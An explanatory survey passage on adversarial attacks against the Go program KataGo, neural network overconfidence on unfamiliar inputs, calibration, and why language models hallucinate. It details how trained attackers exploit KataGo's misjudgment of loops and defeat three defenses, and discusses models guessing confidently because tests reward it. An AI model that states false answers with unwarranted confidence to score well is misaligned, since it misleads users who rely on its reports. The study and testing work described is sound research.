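The fall at move 250 gave some warning, but the estimate was back above 99% four moves later. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate more typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed late, often just one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. That may be because its training had included a great many of these positions. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the attacker's network is much smaller than KataGo's.

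### Why the network misjudges loops

The leading explanation comes from David Wu. KataGo's network mostly passes information between neighboring points on the board, one layer at a time. To count the liberties of a long group, it probably relays a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or has branches. In a loop, the total can travel around and include the same liberties again, so the network might count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has five. It would then rate the ring as safe when it is close to capture.

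Self-play produced few games that required a better method of counting. David Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a method that fails only on loops would fit nearly all of the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop mattered by changing the color of a single stone. This broke the loop without affecting which groups would survive or the best next moves, but it greatly changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, David Wu describes similar tests, in which closing a loop caused the error but surrounding a group without one did not. He had noticed the weakness in 2020 or 2021 and found it in other Go programs too. When another member challenged his explanation, he agreed it was not proven.

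### Why more search often didn't help

A search that looked far enough ahead would reach the capture, but one that stops earlier relies on the network's evaluation, which is wrong. The attacker's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

The attacker also learned to set traps that KataGo could avoid only by looking further ahead. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits and 25 that it lost at ten million. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the games at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before it in the games at ten million. If ten moves are worth considering at each turn, looking two moves further ahead takes about 100 times as much search.

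Extra search helped in easier positions. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions it had misplayed with 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness, training new attackers against each.

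The first defense was to train KataGo on positions with loops. In December 2022, David Wu began using such positions to start about 0.08% of its self-play games, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 400 games against the May 2023 version at 1,600 visits. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

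The same thing happened the next year. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the full version of the study, reports that adding positions from two newer attackers to KataGo's training cut their win rates from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. But another new attacker then won 75% of games against the resulting May 2024 version at 4,096 visits. One of the two attackers whose positions were added had not used loops. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, which brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life.

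For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. The table shows how the best new attackers did against each defended program at 65,536 visits.

| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defended program's |
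|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions (May 2024 KataGo) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last share is so high because it includes the attacker's earlier training against KataGo, while the transformer program had relatively little training. The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original version won 66% of games against the defended one.

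The transformer's failure suggests that passing information between neighbors does not fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore strategies that would expose its mistakes. But *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in a network trained on a million games between strong human players. Starting from positions with loops, the original attacker beat this network about 70% of the time. Loops are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples may be the common cause.

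The type of network still seems to matter. When Ju and colleagues trained a network that included some transformer layers on the same human games, the attacker's success rate fell to 24%. But they didn't train a new attacker against it, and new attackers defeated all three of Tseng and colleagues' defenses. It is also unclear whether the newest versions of KataGo are still vulnerable, because Tseng and colleagues tested none later than May 2024.

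### Could this happen without an attacker?

The 97% figure comes from games against an opponent that deliberately creates loops, so it doesn't measure how often KataGo would fail by accident. The loop attacker needed about a million training games. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. If doubtful loops arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, misjudging every one of them would lower KataGo's win rate in ordinary games by less than 0.1 percentage points.

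KataGo misjudges a loop however it came about, so the attacker exploited a weakness that was already there. An amateur can respond correctly to these attacks almost every time. A program can therefore be far better than people on average and still be confidently wrong about positions that people find easy. In Scientific American, David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases." Such a weakness can go almost unnoticed through years of ordinary use. How much it matters without an attacker depends on how often the bad cases arise.

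Some weaknesses do show up in ordinary games. Go programs often misjudge ladders, even with thousands of visits per move. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board, often the first tactic a beginner learns. Whether the chased stones escape can depend on a single stone on the far side. KataGo avoids the problem because a hand-written routine works out the ladders and gives the results to the network.

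A program can be slow to detect that it is losing even when its opponent is simply playing well, as AlphaGo was in its loss to Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee's unexpected 78th move impressed the commentators, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, said in a comment quoted by NPR (2016) that the program's network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on move 79, and that the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87.

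This was a much milder failure than KataGo's. Lee's move was not one any amateur would have found, and the professional commentator Michael Redmond called it "really brilliant", according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). A program with a 70% chance of winning would also still lose three games in ten, so a single loss doesn't show that AlphaGo was overconfident. Its estimate fell eight moves after the mistake, with 93 moves left in the game.

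## Why do neural networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier has to divide its confidence among the classes in its training data, so an X-ray network whose only labels are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will assign one of them even to a photograph of a cat. That explains why it always gives an answer, but not why its confidence can be high. Two well-known results seem to conflict on this point. A proof shows that confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from the training data, but in a set of experiments, predictions on unfamiliar inputs drifted toward a fixed default guess.

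### How scores become confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With K classes and scores f₁ to f_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is "cat", and its confidence is 67%.

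Softmax assigns no probability to "none of these", so if a classifier for cats, dogs and horses is given a picture of a truck, the three probabilities still add up to 100%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, not on how high the scores are. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 give the same 67% for "cat" as scores of 2, 1 and 0, so a picture that matches every class badly can get the same confidence as one that matches "cat" well. Confidence is low only when the leading classes score about the same.

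Language models also use softmax, but they use it to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, so they can write "I don't know", which an ordinary classifier can't. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that their confidence is harder to measure than a classifier's because they don't choose from a fixed list of answers.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

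*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the proof for networks built from a common type of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. A ReLU passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a bend. A network of these units is linear in pieces. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes at a constant rate.

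The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any input and multiply all its values by a growing number. This moves the input outward along a straight line.
2. The regions have flat sides and no dents, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, each class score rises or falls along the line at its own constant rate.
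4. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit.
5. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Nothing in the network's computation requires an input to resemble examples of the class it picks. Outside its training data, the network extends the last straight piece of the function it learned, as the small networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² did.

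With two classes, softmax simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. Suppose the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance.

| Distance | Gap between scores | Confidence | Confidence if all scores are halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a popular form of recalibration that divides every score by the same number. Developers choose that number so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of known examples. Dividing by two only doubles the distance at which the network reaches 99.3% confidence. As Hein and colleagues note, such adjustments can't prevent the problem.

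The theorem assumes that no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It holds for almost every direction, because in a few directions two classes tie for the highest rate. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. This condition matters most in practice, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so a real image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data.

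Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with images. They multiplied random noise by increasing amounts until a network was 99.9% confident about it. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs. Many pixel values then exceeded the valid range, but when the researchers cut them back to fit, each network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

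Unfamiliar photographs had a milder effect. A network trained on ten kinds of objects and animals averaged 95% confidence on new pictures of the same kinds and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes. Its confidence on the house numbers would have been 10% if it had spread it evenly across the ten classes. Confidence still partly distinguished the familiar pictures from the house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.85.

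Softmax alone doesn't cause the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, has low confidence far from its training data even though it uses softmax. Its scores depend on how close the input is to the training examples. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

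### Predictions that drift toward a default

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move toward a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess matches how often each class appears in the training data. For a network that estimates a number by minimizing squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

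The researchers trained networks on eight sets of images and text, then tested them on changed inputs such as sketches, blurred faces, and skin photographs from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model could do so, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the default. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images because it comes from one set of product reviews, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. The network would probably have been less confident on those reviews anyway.

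The researchers also examined the networks' layers to find out why this happens. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants, called biases, that don't depend on the input. Training tunes the weights to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers calculated the networks' output from the biases alone, it was close to the default guess.

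Predictions did not always move toward the default. Images that the researchers had altered to mislead a digit classifier produced a stronger internal signal than ordinary ones, and the predictions moved away from the default. A network that estimated people's ages from their faces drifted toward the default when the pictures were blurred, but speckled noise made it give higher ages instead, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

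### How both results can be true

Rocha and colleagues argue that the two results describe different conditions. They give three reasons why a network's output might settle on a constant instead of growing more extreme: softmax keeps the output between 0 and 1, normalization layers limit the size of internal signals, and the output depends mostly on the network's bias terms when high-dimensional inputs are very unfamiliar.

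The first reason explains why a classifier can't output a probability of 500%, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over confidence, because a probability of 99.9% is within the permitted range and is what the theorem predicts.

Normalization rules out the theorem's result in some networks. A common form, layer normalization, rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size for each input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that a single such layer keeps a trained network's expected output within limits, however far the input is from the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but small real networks behaved as predicted. Beyond the training data, the outputs of networks with the layer leveled off, while those of networks without it continued in a straight line.

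Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, showed that confidence can approach 100% only if the gap between scores grows without limit, so layer normalization prevents this by limiting the gap. Batch normalization may not, because it rescales signals by amounts fixed during training, so a very distant input can still produce very large signals. Even when the gap is limited, confidence can still be high, since a gap of 5 between the scores of two classes gives 99.3% confidence.

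Normalization also can't be the main reason for the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. They compared networks with layer normalization, batch normalization and no normalization, and the internal signals behaved similarly in all three.

How the inputs are unfamiliar probably matters more. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers strengthens whatever pattern it contains, and eventually the same units stay active while their signals keep growing. Rotating a digit or redrawing a photograph as a sketch disrupts the patterns that the weights respond to, so the signals shrink. The deliberately misleading images also fit this explanation, because they strengthened the signals.

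On this view, the 80% confidence on house numbers has drifted only part of the way from the 95% on familiar pictures to the default of 10%. Kang and colleagues measured averages over whole test sets, so a network could still be wrong and very confident on individual images.

Today's large language models meet neither of the theorem's main requirements. They contain normalization layers, and their input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up the way numbers can. The theorem therefore explains a chatbot's confident mistakes poorly. It applies better to networks that have no such layers and whose inputs can fall far outside the training range, such as readings from a faulty sensor.

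### When a plausible default is worse than a wild output

Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate patients' weights from photographs so that staff can calculate drug doses. If an unusual photograph leads to an estimate of 900 kilograms, anyone can see the mistake, and a simple range check would catch it. If the network instead falls back on the average of its training data, it might output 75 kilograms, which would be a dangerous overestimate for a small child but is a plausible weight for a patient. Rocha and colleagues make the general point that a believable constant arouses less suspicion than an output that is visibly growing extreme.

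The default does have an advantage, since an average is usually closer to the truth than a wild output. Which failure does more harm depends on whether anyone checks the outputs and how much damage a moderate error does.

For classifiers, whether the default output warns the user also depends on how common each class was in training. With ten equally common classes, a network that reverts to the default has about 10% confidence, which is a clear warning. But if 95% of a medical network's training scans were healthy, the default is "healthy" with 95% confidence. That figure would reflect how common healthy scans were in the training data, and a doctor could easily mistake it for a finding about the patient.

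Some networks output higher uncertainty as their estimates drift toward the average. Kang and colleagues trained networks to output both an estimate and a margin of error, and the margin tended to widen on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained only to minimize squared error outputs a single number with no margin, so users can't tell from the output that it has drifted.

Developers can also choose training goals that make the default safe. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points each choice would earn: 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best default is to abstain. This network abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the right label, almost never abstained,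 because abstaining is never the right label in its training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that language models also fall back on defaults, which depend on the examples used in post-training.

### Why good calibration does not carry over

A network's calibration depends on the data as well as the network. Suppose a network labels 1,000 clear photographs with 90% confidence in each label, and 900 of the labels are correct. It then labels 1,000 foggy photographs with the same confidence, but only 600 are correct. A recalibration rule based on the clear photographs would leave the 90% unchanged, because it matches the network's accuracy on those photographs. To correct the overconfidence in fog, developers would need foggy photographs with known answers, and they often don't have examples of the conditions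 that cause errors.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of strength. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, of networks trained on small photographs in ten categories. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

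| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion but much less well under severe distortion. Averaging the predictions of several networks held up best, probably because networks that agree on familiar pictures often disagree on distorted ones, which lowers the confidence of the average.

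Neither temperature scaling nor averaging helped in every case. In a test of predicting ad clicks, the researchers simulated change by replacing some of the information with random values. Temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7 to 11.3 points, and with averaging, the error was 10.0. In a test that mixed DNA from known and unknown kinds of bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. The networks could only name kinds they had learned, so every answer about an unknown kind was wrong.

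Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image classifier designs were underconfident on familiar photographs and often became better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. On a fresh set of photographs collected to match a standard test, their calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of older designs rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The recent designs' accuracy fell more than their confidence did, as in older networks, but because they started out underconfident, this brought the two closer together without making the networks better at detecting their mistakes.

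Recalibration is riskier when a network is underconfident on familiar inputs, because that underconfidence helps offset overconfidence when conditions change. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method, reduced the calibration error of one recent network, ConvNeXt, from 9.4 to 1.6 points on familiar photographs. But under the most severe distortions, it raised the calibration error of another recent network, EVA, by 3.4 points.

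Language models have a similar problem when questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, none newer than 2025, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Most were underconfident on science trivia, which was easy for them, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. Recalibrating these models on the trivia would raise their confidence, making their overconfidence on the puzzles worse.

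One of the six sets varied the difficulty of a single type of question. Models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from US life tables. The models' confidence fell as the questions got harder, but not by enough. When the guess had to be within one year, their confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Across the whole set, models trained to reason before answering had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other models.

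Training can help models stay calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models on math problems to give accurate confidence estimates before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on graduate-level science questions and trivia, though errors remained. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence under a distribution shift, while a new training method brought confidence close to accuracy.

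Good results on familiar data are still a poor guide to which method will work well on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods on data other than what they were calibrated on. One version was well calibrated on its original data but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities on a different set of math problems.

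## Why do language models answer when they do not know?

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact.

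The influential paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text leads models to produce false statements even when the training text contains none, and that most tests then reward models for guessing. A revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain its products' mistakes, but anyone can check the mathematics.

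### How error-free text can lead to false statements

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones.

Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training data and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this quiz. It marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

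error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones, so V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total the training data gives them.

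The proof goes roughly like this:

1. A false statement above the cutoff is a quiz mistake. It makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its quiz error rate.
2. A valid statement at or below the cutoff is also a quiz mistake. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the quiz. If δ is near zero, the model also generates statements from below the cutoff about 30% of the time.
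3. Valid statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.

Suppose a base model has to name the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. With no information about the person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it marks every date as false. That is correct for the false half of the quiz but wrong for the valid half, so its quiz error rate is 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. A randomly chosen date is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

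A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows this because the model's δ would be large, but pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a model gave the statements above the cutoff too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

This kind of calibration concerns how often a model generates certain statements, not whether its confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. A model that declined to answer every question it would get wrong could have a large δ and still be very reliable. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and declined all other questions, would never hallucinate.

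### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues derived a minimum error rate for facts like this, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, known as singletons, estimates how often a question will concern a fact that isn't in the data at all. The errors come from those missing facts rather than from the singletons, which the model may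 remember perfectly well.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers the model never saw. You can therefore imagine someone choosing those answers at random after training has finished, and no training method could do better than chance on them. With a probability of at least 99%,

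error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the bound is 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for a million. "About 20%" therefore assumes a very large training set.

The result also has these conditions:

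- Each question has one right answer, which is unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- The training data contains no errors, and users ask about each fact as often as it comes up in training.
- The model declines to answer about as often as the training text does.

Kalai and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to assume users' questions match the training data, and they expect even more errors when the two differ. But if people mostly ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training data, a model will make fewer errors than the bound suggests.

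Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons affect false statements in very simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of singletons. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows this slower rise because the models also became less well calibrated.

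Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. (The reviewers listed for the study, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be two of the researchers who proved the theorem, so it was not a fully independent check.)

Singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, don't explain everything language models invent. Models have often invented references, even though a published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other articles' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

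### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist largely because of tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer with factual errors.

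They compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini scores lower than o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

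The last row also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. When it guessed on nearly all the others, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, so roughly 9% of those guesses were right.

The standard remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), or (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows the results for a model that is 60% confident, assuming its confidence is accurate.

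| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

At t = 0.75, for example, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main tests developers already use and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

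### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

When the question included no scoring information, the check reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, for instance from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The next table gives average scores per question with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

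| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the check helped further. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved scores when there was no penalty for errors, but they used a different procedure there: because declining had no benefit, the model picked the better of its two answers. That result doesn't show that a model can decline more often without losing accuracy.

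At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were told the penalty and still answered too often. Stating the penalty can't help a model much unless it can estimate its own chance of being right. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether models trained under such scoring would learn to make that estimate.

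### How post-training can damage calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why base models tend to be well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its favored answers a 70% probability on a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering the probability would improve its predictions of the text, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch.

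Rewarding a model only for right answers encourages it to always give the likeliest one. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). One that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. But if you ask this second model ten times, you get the same answer ten times, which suggests 100% confidence in an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right.

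GPT-4 is the usual historical example of a model whose calibration worsened during training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes calibration curves, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, made its calibration worse. The report also found that post-training improved the model's factual accuracy, so a model can become more accurate and less calibrated at the same time.

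Later evidence mostly supports this. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open-ended questions, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The base version and one trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a third, also trained to favor the better of two replies, was much worse. Separately, base models became underconfident when they reasoned through math problems before answering, because their most common answer was almost always right even when many samples disagreed with it.

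The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning left its expected calibration error at 13.5 percentage points, while training it to imitate its own correct answers on the same tasks brought the error down to 3.4.

Post-training may also teach models to sound sure. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score replies during training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favor confident replies, whether or not the replies are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. *On the effectiveness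 of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that three small models were most overconfident after training that rewarded only correctness, and less so when the reward also depended on stated confidence.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Researchers who study the internal activity of language models have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or declines. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts:

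1. A user's question activates features that lead the model to decline. This is the default.
2. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the default, and the model answers.
3. An unfamiliar name, such as the invented "Michael Batkin", doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so the model declines.

When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model invented a sport for Michael Batkin. The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so the model produced a plausible answer even though it couldn't recall any of his papers.

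Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Strengthening the feature for unknown names made a model decline questions about famous ones, and strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about people and things that don't exist. The features were identified in base models but also controlled whether the post-trained versions declined. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the models to decline using features that already tracked whether a name was familiar.

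Familiarity with a name is usually a good guide to whether a model can answer correctly, because training text that often mentions a person usually includes the main facts about them. It fails on obscure facts about well-known people. Both studies used older models and fairly simple questions, and Anthropic's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It is unclear how much of this applies to the models of late 2026.

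### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

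The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored higher than that, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or got partly right. This is different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

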